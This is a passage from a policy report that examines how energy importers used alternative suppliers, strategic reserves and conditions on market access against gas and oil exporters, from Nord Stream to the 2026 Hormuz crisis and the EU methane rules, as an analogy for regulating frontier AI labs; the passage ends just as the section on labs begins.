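| Norway | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Germany and three small neighbours | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Turkey | 0 | 0 | +1.3 |
| Yearly cost of the project | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Nord Stream was worth building for Russia and Germany even if it carried no additional gas, because it ended Ukraine's and Belarus's control of the route. South Stream alone would have done much the same, but once Nord Stream was in place, South Stream added too little to justify its cost. This is consistent with Clayton and colleagues' estimates, which suggest that the first alternative is worth far more than the next.

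The Nabucco result is more awkward for advocates of diversification. The pipeline would have reduced Russia's bargaining power by almost as much as Nord Stream increased it, yet the EU would have gained almost nothing. Turkey would have received most of the benefit because it was a large buyer and also controlled the route. Most of the rest would have gone to Iraq, a producer not previously connected to the network.

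The section of the planned Nabucco pipeline linking central and south-eastern Europe would have been useful even if it carried no gas. It would have cost €0.5 billion a year and brought Turkey, the Balkans and the north-western producers gains of €1 billion, simply because Norwegian and Dutch gas could have flowed through it. These gains depended on keeping the pipe open to every supplier. Hubert and Cobanli found that Russia would lose interest in South Stream if it had to let competitors use that pipeline's similar section.

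These numbers depend on the rule used to divide the gains. Hubert and Cobanli (2014) repeated the calculation with the nucleolus, a rule that minimizes the largest complaint of any group, and found that none of the pipelines had any strategic value. They note that the Shapley results match what investors actually did, which is some reason to prefer them. Neither calculation accounts for the chance that a supplier would turn off the gas at great cost to itself.

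### Germany and the cut-off of 2022

That omission mattered most for Germany. It got reasonable terms from Gazprom because it could also buy from Norway and the Netherlands, and for years Russian gas looked like a bargain. Nord Stream added a third route for Russian gas, after those through Ukraine and Belarus, but no new supplier. By 2021 Russia provided about 55% of Germany's gas imports, and Germany had no LNG terminal of its own. *Nord Stream 2 Pipeline* (Stubblefield, 2026), a later case study, concludes that such infrastructure can give an exporting country power it can exploit.

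After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia reduced gas deliveries in stages. Flows through Nord Stream fell to 40% of capacity in June and 20% in July, and stopped by early September. The European benchmark gas price, normally around €20 per megawatt-hour, briefly passed €300 in August. The EU's gas import bill roughly tripled from the year before to nearly €400 billion, and European governments committed more than €500 billion to protecting households and firms. Germany had to nationalise its largest gas importer, Uniper.

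The EU reduced its reliance on Russian gas faster than most people had thought possible. Russia supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports in 2021 and about 15% in 2023. Germany opened its first floating gas terminal in December 2022, within a year of deciding to build it. New supply was only part of the reason. The EU also used about 13% less gas in 2022, partly because the weather was mild and some factories stopped production.

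Europe could have bought some of this protection in advance. Schulte modelled what would happen if every EU country met the diversification target set by the EU's energy regulators, and found that Russian supply in 2025 would be about a third lower and that higher prices would cost the EU €13.6 billion. That looked like a lot to pay for security in 2019, but it is small compared with the bill for 2022. The two figures measure different things, however, and a one-third reduction would have softened the shock without preventing it.

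### Why it worked for some importers

An alternative supply gave importers leverage only if the infrastructure for it was built or nearly built. Lithuania got its discount when its terminal ship was nearly finished. The Nabucco pipeline was planned for a decade but never built, so it never gave the EU another supplier. Germany's terminals arrived after the price had peaked, so they helped end the emergency but gave Germany no leverage during it.

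Backup suppliers were also much less useful to countries that other buyers could outbid. Europe replaced Russian gas in 2022 largely by paying more for LNG than anyone else. Pakistan, which also relied on LNG, could not match those prices and suffered power cuts.

Importers also benefited because Gazprom had few other customers for the same gas. In 2016 it produced about 420 bcm and sent 180 bcm to Europe, mostly from fields with no pipeline to China. Losing a European buyer would have been expensive, so Gazprom made concessions in commercial disputes. But in 2022 Russia accepted the loss of European buyers for the sake of its war, and Gazprom reported its first annual loss in more than two decades for 2023. Dependence on a market restrains a seller only while the seller cares more about sales than about its other goals.

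Sharing the Klaipėda terminal with neighbouring countries made it more valuable. It has far more capacity than Lithuania needs and could meet most of the Baltic states' demand. After a pipeline joined Estonia to Finland in 2020, Finnish gas prices moved close to Baltic ones, from a gap of as much as €10 per megawatt-hour a few months earlier, according to the University of Turku's *Emerging role of Lithuanian LNG terminal*. A consultancy study described in PortNews' *LNG terminal in Klaipėda efficiently guarantees gas supply competition in the region* (2018) estimated that Gazprom could charge 11% to 20% more in the region without the terminal, and found that a planned pipeline from Poland would not be enough by itself to keep prices competitive. However, Lithuanian gas users paid the levy, while customers in neighbouring countries got some of the benefit without paying it.

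The spare capacity proved useful in a crisis. LNG made up only 35% of Lithuania's gas imports in 2018, when Russian gas was often the better buy. *LNG Contracts & LNG Benchmarking* (Paipoliene, 2024) shows the share rising to 78% in 2022 and 84% in 2023. In April 2022 Lithuania chose to stop importing Russian gas for its own use, months before Germany lost its supply.

### From Russian to American gas

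Much of the gas that replaced Russia's came from the United States, which by 2025 supplied more than half of the EU's LNG and about a quarter of all its gas imports. Some now arrives through Klaipėda, where a Ukrainian company recently imported its first cargo of American LNG, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Energy's *For the first time a cargo of natural gas*. In the trade deal of July 2025, the EU pledged to buy $750 billion of American energy over three years.

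This dependence is looser than the old one. Many private companies sell American gas, ships can come from elsewhere if a contract ends, and buyers can often redirect a cargo. No American exporter can set a separate price for Lithuania as Gazprom did. But all of them need export licences from the US government, which suspended new approvals for most countries in January 2024 while it reviewed its policy. Existing shipments continued, but the decision showed that the government could still limit new exports.

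The EU has meanwhile narrowed its own choices with a regulation, adopted in January 2026, that phases out the remaining Russian gas by late 2027. There are good reasons for the ban, but it also makes it harder for the EU to threaten to return to Russian gas. American officials have already cited Europe's need for their gas in arguing against its methane and due diligence rules.

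## What did oil and gas reserves gain for the countries that held them?

Germany's floating gas terminals opened after the price of gas had peaked. A reserve can help meet demand until new supplies arrive, because the fuel is already in the country when the supplier stops delivering. It also reduces the harm from waiting, which according to bargaining theory should discourage a seller from cutting supplies. Oil importers have held large reserves for fifty years and have released them together six times, so there is some evidence on both points.

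### The embargo of 1973–74

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and a coalition led by Egypt and Syria, Arab oil producers cut their output. They threatened further cuts every month until Israel left the territories it had occupied in 1967. They also stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands, which they accused of supporting Israel. At the worst point the market had lost more than 4 million barrels a day. The official price of Gulf oil rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 by January 1974.

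The Arab oil embargo on the United States and the Netherlands achieved little by itself. Oil companies sent Arab oil to other buyers and non-Arab oil to the Americans and the Dutch, which spread the shortage across all importers. The producers' general cut in output caused the harm, and governments responded to it separately. In November 1973 the nine members of the European Community called on Israel to end its occupation of the territory it had held since 1967, and Japan said it might have to reconsider its policy towards Israel. The producers then spared most of the Community a planned cut and reclassified Japan as a friendly country. They lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974 without getting the Israeli withdrawal they had demanded.

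Sixteen industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in November 1974 to avoid having to make separate deals again. Its founding treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, has chapters on holding reserves, cutting consumption and sharing the remaining oil. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* credits the agency with improving energy security without self-sufficiency, and proposes something similar for AI.

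### How the rules work

Each IEA member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports (the treaty originally required 60). The requirement is based on average daily net imports in the previous calendar year, according to the IEA, and excludes naphtha, a raw material for plastics, and fuel for international shipping. Companies' commercial stocks count towards the total, as does oil held abroad under an agreement with the host country. The IEA then deducts 10% for inaccessible oil, such as the layer at the bottom of a tank. A country with net imports of 1 million barrels a day therefore needs about 100 million barrels of eligible oil to meet the requirement. Net exporters have no obligation. In 2005 these were Canada, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, according to the IEA.

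Ninety days on paper is less than 90 days in a crisis, because refineries need some of the commercial stock just to keep running.

The sharing mechanism starts when the group as a whole loses 7% of its normal supply. Members must then cut consumption by 7%, or by 10% if the loss reaches 12%. Stocks cover the remaining shortfall, and each member's contribution depends on its share of the group's total stock obligation. A single member that loses more than 7% can also ask for help, but must absorb the first 7% itself.

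Suppose two members each import and consume 10 units a day, and an exporter's embargo cuts the first member's imports to 8. The group has lost 10% of its supply, so each member cuts its consumption to 9.3 units. Together they need 18.6 units but receive only 18, so each draws 0.3 from its stocks. Each is then entitled to 9 units of new supply. The second member must therefore pass one unit to the first, which leaves both with the same supply, so the exporter gains nothing by embargoing only one of them.

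Members have never activated this mechanism.

### 1979, when nobody used the stocks

Iran's oil exports stopped at the end of 1978 as strikes and revolution spread. Saudi Arabia and others replaced part of the loss, leaving a shortage of perhaps 4 or 5% of world supply, below the threshold for sharing. Sweden asked the agency to activate the sharing mechanism on its behalf, and the other members declined. In March 1979 they promised to cut their oil demand by 5%, but few did much about it.

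In 1979, governments and companies feared that worse was coming, so they bought more oil to add to their stocks, which enlarged the shortage. The price rose from about $13 a barrel to about $34 over the next two years, far more than a 5% loss of supply would suggest. The stocks did nothing for importers that year because their owners held on to them instead of using them.

In 1984 the agency changed its approach so that members could act together without waiting for a 7% loss of supply. According to a US government notice in the Federal Register (1998), it had concluded that in most disruptions a prompt, coordinated release of stocks could restore supply quickly and limit the economic damage.

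### The releases of 1991 to 2022

| Release | Volume | Price of crude oil | How the disruption ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, Gulf War | Plan for 2.5 million barrels a day | Fell by a third in one day | Military force drove Iraq out of Kuwait |
| 2005, Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels | Fell from about $70 to $63 in two weeks | Companies repaired the damage |
| 2011, Libyan civil war | 60 million barrels | Fell 6% in one day, recovered in about two weeks | The government lost the war |
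| 2022, invasion of Ukraine (two releases) | 183 million barrels | Rose for a week after the first release, fell later in the year | Russia continued the war |

The stocks probably mattered less to the 1991 price fall than the news that Iraq could not stop Saudi exports. Traders learned this within hours of the start of the bombing of Iraq, which began on the day the plan to release them came into force. The United States offered about 34 million barrels, and buyers took only 17 million.

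The 2011 release is a better test because it surprised the market on a fairly quiet day. The price recovered quickly, but it might have risen even higher without the release, so the recovery does not prove that the release failed. Economists have to model what the price would otherwise have been, and their estimates depend heavily on the model they use. The US Treasury estimated in July 2022 that the American and allied releases that year had lowered US petrol prices by between 17 and 42 cents a gallon. The upper figure is about two and a half times the lower, though even the lower one is a real benefit to drivers.

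There is no good evidence that reserves changed a hostile government's behavior in any of these episodes. Two of the five releases did not involve a hostile supplier. In the other three, governments released oil in response to what Iraq and Russia had already done, and their reserves did not make either country reverse course.

### What the Iran war did to supply

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a much harder test. About 20 million barrels of oil a day, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025. After Iran threatened shipping, exports through the strait fell to less than a tenth of their pre-war level within two weeks, according to the IEA (2026).

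On 11 March the IEA's 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, more than twice the amount released in 2022. They held over 1.2 billion barrels in public stocks and another 600 million that companies stored under government orders. The IEA (2026) later listed pledges of 426 million barrels, including 172 million from the United States, 80 million from Japan and 22.5 million from South Korea. Canada's 24 million came from extra production rather than stocks.

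The price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose from about $85 to $99 in the week of the announcement. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, calculated that 400 million barrels would cover only four weeks of the disruption. Governments could not release the oil that fast. The consultancy expected them to release about 3.3 million barrels a day, but members had released around 164 million barrels by mid-May (Euronews, 2026), or roughly 2.6 million a day.

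Gulf oil output in April was 14.4 million barrels a day below its pre-war level. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for May shows how the rest of the world coped. Total stocks, including commercial ones, fell by about 4 million barrels a day in March and April, a little over a quarter of the April loss. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent some exports by routes that avoid the strait, and Atlantic producers raised their exports by 3.5 million barrels a day. The market had also been in surplus before the war. Consumers made up much of the remaining shortfall by using less oil, and one measure of the physical price of crude reached $144 a barrel.

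The stocks lasted longer than four weeks because they never had to cover the whole gap. By early October, members had released 325 million barrels (Xinhua, *325 mln barrels of oil released from strategic reserves*, 2026) and still held roughly 1.1 billion (Fitzgerald, *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks*, 2026). The worst shortages by autumn were in diesel, but about 70% of the pledged oil was crude, which is little help when refineries are damaged or short of capacity.

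### Whether Iran changed course

Any bargaining power that stocks gave importers over Iran should have shown in the summer, when the United States and Iran reached an interim agreement in June that could have reopened the strait. Oil had already fallen by more than $40 from its level in early May, to around $82, and the June edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* attributed part of the earlier decline to faster stock releases. Cheaper oil made it easier for Washington to hold out. But a US blockade was also severely restricting Iran's own exports, and nobody has shown how much the stocks contributed to the deal compared with the blockade.

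The agreement broke down within weeks anyway. The strait was effectively closed again in early July, and the oil price reached $105 on 23 July. By then importers were in a weaker position than in March. OECD governments' oil stocks had fallen by the end of May to their lowest level since December 1990, and the August edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* warned that the remaining buffers were shrinking fast. *The Strait of Hormuz crisis threatened Asia's oil and gas lifeline* (Silver, 2026) quotes an analyst who compared the previous four months to living on a credit card that would soon reach its limit. The stock figures are published monthly, so Iran's government could also see that importers' reserves were running down.

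Oil started moving again in the autumn. Crude exports from the Gulf averaged about 13 million barrels a day in November, about 80% of the pre-war level, according to the Associated Press's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026). About two-thirds went through the strait at night in tankers under American protection, and most of the rest went by pipeline. Iran was stepping up its attacks at the time. Oil stocks had given importers the months they needed to arrange these workarounds, but had not stopped Iran from attacking ships.

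One threat from an ally did get a result during the crisis. In the autumn, President Trump warned that he might ban exports of American diesel unless other rich countries put more of their own on the market. The G7 governments then agreed to release up to 100 million barrels of diesel and other oil, although Abnett and Hansen (2026), in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*, report that some analysts and governments doubted how much of this was new. Holding reserves had not freed these countries from pressure by a supplier, and releasing them had become one of the supplier's demands.

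### Countries with large stocks and countries without

Khaosod English's *Oil Reserves* (2026) compared Asian countries' stocks at the start of the war. Japan had enough for 254 days of consumption, South Korea 208 and China 200. India had 74 days, the Philippines 60 and Indonesia 20. Pakistan's energy minister later said his country had enough crude for five to seven days, according to Al Jazeera's *Global energy crisis highlights meagre oil buffers in developing world* (2026).

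Countries with larger reserves generally fared better. An S&P strategist quoted by Mohanty (2026), in *APPEC*, judged that China and Japan had managed better than anyone else in Asia and credited their reserves. Bangladesh, with about a month's supply at most, limited individuals to 40 litres of fuel a day, and drivers still queued for it. But South Korea's large stocks evidently did not reassure its government, which, according to The Nation Thailand's *Asia revives crisis playbook as oil shock pushes 'worst-case' measures* (2026), had moved to worst-case emergency measures within a month of the war's start, as had the Philippines.

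The comparison overstates how much the stocks helped, because countries with large stocks also tend to be rich enough to outbid others for the remaining cargoes, and China also had spare refining capacity. Needing less oil can protect a country better than storing it. Kilian, Plante and Richter (2026) estimated in *U.S. economy less vulnerable to geopolitical oil price shocks* that the war's effect on American growth was one-twentieth of what it would have been in 1980. The United States now uses less oil relative to the size of its economy and exports more than it imports.

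China's oil stocks, perhaps 1.4 billion barrels, gave it influence over other importers. By drawing on them and cutting its imports, it left more crude for everyone else. But on 5 March it also ordered its largest refineries to stop exporting petrol and diesel (Fortune, 2026), which worsened shortages in neighbouring countries that depended on Chinese fuel. The large reserve let Beijing choose whether to ease or worsen other countries' shortages, but neither choice reopened the strait.

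### The EU's gas storage targets

The EU had required its members to hold oil stocks for decades but had no such rule for gas when Russia began restricting supplies in 2021. Gazprom, the Russian supplier, controlled about a tenth of the EU's gas storage capacity and let its sites run unusually low before the invasion of Ukraine. Those sites accounted for about half of the EU's shortfall that winter.

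In June 2022 the EU required members to fill their gas storage to 80% by that November and to 90% by November in later years, and introduced checks on who could operate the sites. Storage was about 95% full by November 2022, and after a mild winter more than half of the gas was still there in spring. Russia did not restore the flow, but cutting it, which was Gazprom's strongest threat, did not cause the winter shortages that might have turned European voters against supporting Ukraine.

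Europe's gas reserves were costly because it filled them in the most expensive summer on record. Germany's market operator, Trading Hub Europe, spent about €8.7 billion on gas for storage in 2022 and later sold it at a heavy loss. German gas users paid a levy to cover the loss until the end of 2025, when the federal government took over the remaining €3.4 billion.

Filling a reserve also weakens a country's position as a buyer, because a public deadline lets every seller know that it must buy. In early 2025, gas for delivery that summer cost more than gas for the following winter, so a company that stored it could expect to lose money. Traders blamed the EU's storage target. The EU then allowed members to reach the 90% target at any time between 1 October and 1 December, and to fall short of it in difficult market conditions.

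### Whether reserves deter a cut-off

The best defence of reserves is that they may deter embargoes. Arab producers have not repeated the embargo of 1973, and a government has less reason to try one if it expects its customers to manage for months without its oil. If reserves do deter embargoes, judging them only by what happened after each release leaves out the crises they prevented.

But other explanations fit the same record. The 1973 embargo had shown that exporters could not keep oil from a chosen country, and high prices then led customers to buy from the North Sea and Alaska. Gulf monarchies also came to depend on American protection. Any of these could have discouraged another embargo even if importers had stored nothing. Iraq did try one in April 2002, stopping its exports for a month in protest at Israeli military action, but no other producers answered its call to join. The importers'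 stocks had not deterred Iraq, though they may have influenced the governments that stayed out.

In 2022, Russia cut off most of its pipeline gas to Europe, which had no compulsory gas reserve, but kept selling oil to Europe, which had a 90-day oil reserve. This suggests that the oil reserve may have deterred Russia from cutting off oil too. But Russia also earned several times as much from oil as from gas, and knew that Europe could replace its oil by tanker. Without evidence from inside the Kremlin, it is impossible to separate these motives.

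Deterrence is also of limited use to a government that wants a supplier to change its conduct, because successful deterrence only keeps the supplier selling as before. To get more, the buyer has to threaten to stop buying, and a reserve can make that threat easier to carry out. Something like this happened in 2022, when importers released stocks while preparing sanctions, and the EU banned most seaborne Russian crude from December. The threat was credible, but Russia sold the oil to India and China at a discount and continued the war.

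## Could energy importers make foreign suppliers change how they produce?

Alternative suppliers and reserves helped importers keep buying fuel on bearable terms, but some importers have recently tried to influence suppliers' conduct as well. One EU law asks foreign oil and gas producers to measure their methane emissions and eventually limit them. Another makes large companies answer for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. The G7 group of rich democracies tried to cap the price at which Russia could sell oil to other countries. The cap targeted price rather than conduct, but it still shows what a coalition can do with a chokepoint it controls.

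### What the EU asked of methane producers

Methane is the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas. It leaks from wells and pipelines, and producers also release it on purpose (venting) or burn it off (flaring).

The EU has no authority over a gas field in Texas or Algeria, so its Methane Regulation, in force since August 2024, places requirements on the companies that import the fuel. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Reducing methane emissions in the energy sector*, gives the original timetable. From 2025, importers had to report certain information about their suppliers' emissions. From 2027, they would have to show that producers measure, report and verify their emissions to a standard equivalent to the EU's. From 2028, they would have to report the fuel's methane intensity, which is the amount of methane producers emit per unit of energy, and from 2030 that intensity would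 have to be below a set maximum.

Only the 2030 limit would require a foreign producer to emit less. The earlier duties correspond to the two least demanding requirements for an AI lab, disclosure and outside testing.

The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires importers to name the producer and state whether it measures emissions both from individual sources and across whole sites, whether an independent body checks the results, and what the producer does to find leaks and restrict venting and flaring. For contracts signed before 4 August 2024, importers only have to describe their efforts to get suppliers to meet the EU's measurement and verification standard.

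All this is hard to prove because gas from many producers mixes in the same pipelines and tanks. The European Commission's *Implementation solutions for the import requirements of Regulation (EU) 2024/1787* (2025) offered several ways to handle this. An importer that can identify the producer may pass documents along the chain of contracts. Otherwise, it may use certificates or a "trace-and-claim" method. Roughly, both link a purchase to records of a verified volume of fuel without tracking the fuel.

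Fines can reach 20% of a company's annual turnover, but authorities may impose them only if doing so does not endanger the security of energy supply. The Commission wanted national rules to allow for delays and cost increases as well as actual disruptions. This weakened the threat of fines from the start, because a supplier could make enforcement harder by warning that it might send its gas elsewhere.

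### How the deadlines slipped

The United States wanted the EU to repeal the law. In a December 2025 document described by EnergyNow (2025), it asked the EU, failing repeal, not to require American emissions data until October 2035. The Commission resisted at first, telling governments that same month that reopening the legislation would create unnecessary uncertainty.

The war with Iran made the Commission's position much harder to hold. On 10 March 2026, European refiners and fuel importers called for a pause in the EU methane regulation. According to Argus Media's *Oil industry seeks EU methane regulation pause* (2026), the producers' association IOGP claimed that up to 43% of the EU's gas imports and 87% of its crude oil imports could fail to comply between 2027 and 2029. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Energy Council Signals Shift to Delivery on EU Methane Regulation* cites an analysis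 by the consultancy Rystad Energy which found that compliant gas could cover EU demand several times over. IOGP and the Environmental Defense Fund were each campaigning for a particular outcome. Their claims may be less contradictory than they look, since a producer can run a clean gas field while its European customer lacks the paperwork to prove it.

The Commission first tried to soften the penalties without changing the law. A working document leaked on 28 May advised governments not to penalize importers before 2030, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission considers three-year postponement of sanctions against energy importers*. The Commission then issued non-binding recommendations in July. S&P Global's *US Department of Energy criticizes EU methane guidance as insufficient* (2026) reports that the US objected that these did not guarantee the same treatment in all 27 member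 states.

On 14 October the Commission gave in and proposed a one-year delay to the EU's methane rules for fossil fuel imports. Parliament voted for a three-year delay and the member states for one year, and on 19 November their negotiators agreed on two years. The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026) lists the new dates.

| Duty on importers | Original start | New start |
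|---|---|---|
| Report information on suppliers' emissions | 2025 | Unchanged |
| Show that producers measure and verify emissions to an equivalent standard | January 2027 | January 2029 |
| Report methane intensity | August 2028 | August 2030 |

Importers will have until May 2030 to show that contracts signed or renewed since August 2024 meet the standard, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026). Parliament approved the deal on 26 November by 341 votes to 224, and only the member states' formal endorsement remains. A working limit on methane intensity in 2030 now looks unlikely, because importers will not start reporting the figures it depends on until that August.

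### Foreign pressure and European lobbying

The exporters got much of what they asked for. In June 2026 the energy ministers of the United States, Qatar, Nigeria and Algeria sent European leaders a joint letter, published in the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S., Qatar, Nigeria, and Algeria Warn Proposed E.U. Methane Regulations Could Disrupt* (2026). They asked the EU to pause the rules, protect contracts signed while it revised them, and drop penalties during the transition, according to ChemXplore's *Qatar pushes EU to amend Methane Regulation in joint open letter*. The EU delayed the rules and advised against early penalties, but it did not repeal the law or give American gas an exemption until 2035.

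European companies and governments made similar requests. The chemical industry association Cefic (2026) published a joint industry statement asking for the import requirements to be postponed. In the Council of the EU's *Impacts of the Methane Regulation on the EU energy security* (2026), the Czech Republic and Slovakia asked for a delay of at least three years. Within days, eleven governments, including Poland, Italy and the Netherlands, had made the same request. Munster (2026) notes in *11 countries demand 3-year delay to EU’s landmark methane rules* that their letter followed a campaign by the fossil fuel industry.

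The timing suggests that American pressure was not enough by itself. In December 2025, Washington demanded repeal or a ten-year delay. The Commission did not propose an amendment until ten months later, after a war had disrupted energy supplies and many member states had come to oppose the timetable.

Pressure from European importers and pressure from foreign producers reinforced each other. Importers warned that they might not find enough compliant fuel, which was true only if producers would not or could not supply the evidence. The more firmly exporters refused, the stronger the importers' case became. The law encouraged this alliance because importers would be fined for their foreign suppliers' failures. CEPS, a Brussels research institute, concludes in *The Methane Regulation has been postponed* that the Commission "bowed to pressure" after strong opposition from both industry and producer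 countries. Exporters probably exerted most of their influence through Europeans who feared losing the gas.

### Qatar and the due diligence directive

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, also adopted in 2024, was more direct because it applied to foreign companies themselves if they had large sales in the EU. They would have to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and supply chains, and act on what they found. They would also need a plan to align their business with the Paris climate agreement. EU governments had to set the maximum fine at no less than 5% of a company's worldwide turnover.

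Qatar, one of the world's largest LNG exporters, objected most loudly. In December 2024 its energy minister, Saad al-Kaabi, who also runs state-owned QatarEnergy, threatened to stop sales to the EU if governments enforced the directive strictly. He repeated the warning in October 2025, according to Reuters' *Qatar and US urge EU to reconsider sustainability rules for LNG trade* (2025), and then wrote to European leaders jointly with the US energy secretary, Chris Wright. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found in *European Union’s Newfound Pragmatism Focuses on Emission Rules* (2025) that Qatar worried most about having to identify and address human rights risks, while American gas companies worried more about methane.

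The EU agreed to weaken the directive in December 2025. It removed the climate plan, capped fines at 3% of turnover, dropped a common EU system for suing companies over harm, and delayed the start until July 2029. European companies are now covered only if they have more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. For foreign companies, the threshold for sales in the EU rose from €450 million to €1.5 billion. *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues, 2026) analyses at length the consequences of removing the climate plan.

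European business had started this process before Qatar made its threat. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in November 2024 that the Commission would simplify the directive, after months of complaints about Europe's competitiveness. In 2025 the leaders of France and Germany called for scrapping it.

Qatar may have affected how far the EU weakened the directive, but the EU was going to weaken it anyway. Raising the thresholds exempted most of the European firms that the directive originally covered, but probably not QatarEnergy, which normally sells Europe several billion euros' worth of gas a year. Removing the climate plan and lowering the fines did answer Qatar's complaints, although European business groups wanted those changes too.

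Qatar never had to show that it would carry out its threat. Despite the concessions, the United States was still urging the EU to relax its corporate responsibility laws in August 2026, according to Gulf Times' *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026).

### The price cap on Russian oil

The EU stopped importing most seaborne Russian crude in December 2022, but it and its allies still had some control over the oil Russia sold elsewhere. Insurers based mainly in London and other western centres covered about 90% of the world's ocean-going shipping, and Greek companies owned many of the tankers. The G7, the EU and Australia therefore barred their companies from carrying, insuring or financing Russian crude sold for more than $60 a barrel. Companies had to keep price records, or obtain a signed statement from a customer if they had no access to the price.

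The coalition wanted to reduce Russia's income without taking its oil off the market, because a shortage would have raised prices for everyone. A threat to block the supply was therefore hard to believe, and the EU had the same difficulty with methane.

The cap seemed to work at first. Russia's main export crude averaged about $49 a barrel in January 2023, more than $30 below the international benchmark, and the Russian government's oil and gas revenue fell by 24% that year. But the EU's own import ban, lower world prices and the loss of gas sales to Europe explain part of the low price and the fall in revenue. By September 2023 the same crude averaged about $83, well above the cap.

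Russia had meanwhile assembled a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners and no western insurance. In October 2026 these ships carried 3.6 million of the 5.4 million barrels of oil that Russia exported by sea each day, according to the *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre. China took at least 30% of the shadow fleet's oil and India at least 15%. The destination of another 47% was unknown.

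Western governments responded by putting individual tankers on sanctions lists, which made them harder to use, but many owners changed flags. The Russian registry has gained 107 shadow tankers since January 2025, most of them already under sanctions, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched to the Russian* (2026). Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, counted 40 tankers sailing under false flags at the end of October, down from 112 a year earlier, while the share of the fleet's deliveries on Russian-flagged ships rose from 6% to 47%.

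Russia earned €754 million a day from fossil fuels in October 2026, the most since December 2022. Its export volume had hardly changed from the month before, so the increase came from higher prices. The coalition still had some leverage, because ships owned or insured in coalition countries carried 37% of Russia's seaborne oil. Wickenden estimates that a fully enforced cap of $30 on crude, with lower caps on oil products, would have reduced Russia's revenue from seaborne oil by 25% that month, or €3.4 billion.

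### Whether producers changed anything

There is no good evidence yet that foreign producers emit less methane because of the EU's law, but more of them now measure their emissions. The law accepts the standards of the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership, a voluntary reporting scheme run by the United Nations. By 2025 the scheme had about 150 member companies, which produced some 42% of the world's oil and gas. Many joined before the law existed, so the law explains only part of the membership, but a company that wants to keep selling to Europe has a clear reason to join. Measurement can also lead to repairs, since a company that finds a leak can often sell the gas it saves.

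The due diligence directive does not apply until 2029, so any effect so far has come from companies preparing for it.

The price cap changed how Russia exports oil, partly for the worse. According to KSE Institute, 93% of the shadow tankers in October 2026 were more than 15 years old, and only 42% had Russian insurance. Old ships with doubtful insurance are more dangerous to the coasts they pass, including those of the countries that imposed the cap. A condition that drives a supplier out of the regulated system can leave the regulator both less safe and less informed.

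### What made the difference

The EU was most willing to be strict with suppliers it did not need. Parliament's October 2026 position on the methane law treated the same fuels differently according to their origin. Most importers would get three more years, but supplies linked to countries under EU import restrictions, chiefly Russia, would keep earlier deadlines, according to EconoTimes' *EU Parliament Backs Three-Year Delay to Methane Rules for Energy Imports* (2026). American gas, which Europe had come to depend on as it moved away from Russian gas, would get the longer deadline. The EU had little to lose by being strict with Russia, since it was already phasing out Russian gas.

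Whether suppliers could sell to other customers mattered just as much. Gazprom accepted the EU's limits in 2018 partly because it could not send most of its European gas to China. LNG exporters can usually ship to Asia instead, as Russia did with its oil. In Hirschman's terms, closing the European market would therefore hurt Gazprom much more than it would hurt a seller whose product travels by ship.

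The methane rules and the price cap also had weak verification. The price cap depended on documents that traders could falsify, and even using a western tanker did not prove that a cargo had sold below the cap. Satellites can detect the largest methane leaks without anyone's permission, which gives the EU an advantage that a regulator of AI labs lacks. The EU's methane regulation required the Commission to set up a public monitoring tool based on satellite data by August 2026. Smaller leaks still have to be measured on the ground, where the supplier's government can interfere. The US Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 2025 to suspend domestic methane reporting until 2034, according to SEEC, a group of Democrats in Congress. That would remove data that American producers might have used to satisfy the EU.

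Importers were rarely united for long. The Commission ran the Gazprom case by itself, but enforcing the methane rules was left to 27 national authorities. At least eleven of their governments wanted a delay. The price cap coalition split in 2025, when the EU, Britain and others lowered the cap on Russian crude to $47.60 a barrel and the United States did not. Some members also kept buying Russian oil indirectly. According to Wickenden, refineries in India, Turkey and Brunei that use Russian crude sold €1.6 billion of oil products to countries sanctioning Russia in October 2026.

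Dependence partly caused the disunity, since the governments most worried about supply had the most reason to abandon a common position. Dependence and the presence of other buyers therefore seem to explain more than the quality of the rules. Better verification would have made the methane law easier to obey without making Europe more willing to refuse gas during a shortage.

The slow timetable was also a weakness. The EU passed the methane law in 2024, when energy markets were fairly calm, and set the first expensive duty for 2027. This gave producers time to prepare, but it also gave opponents more than two years to organise, and the deadline then fell during a supply crisis. The amended law could face the same problem, because the Commission must review it, including its effects on security of supply, by January 2028, a year before the postponed duties begin.

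## Has access to the EU market changed how frontier labs handle safety?

The EU delayed its methane rules because it needed the gas and the producers had other customers. Its AI Act, adopted the same year, also sets conditions that foreign suppliers must meet to sell in Europe. Their influence on a lab depends largely on what it would lose by leaving the EU market.

### What labs earn abroad

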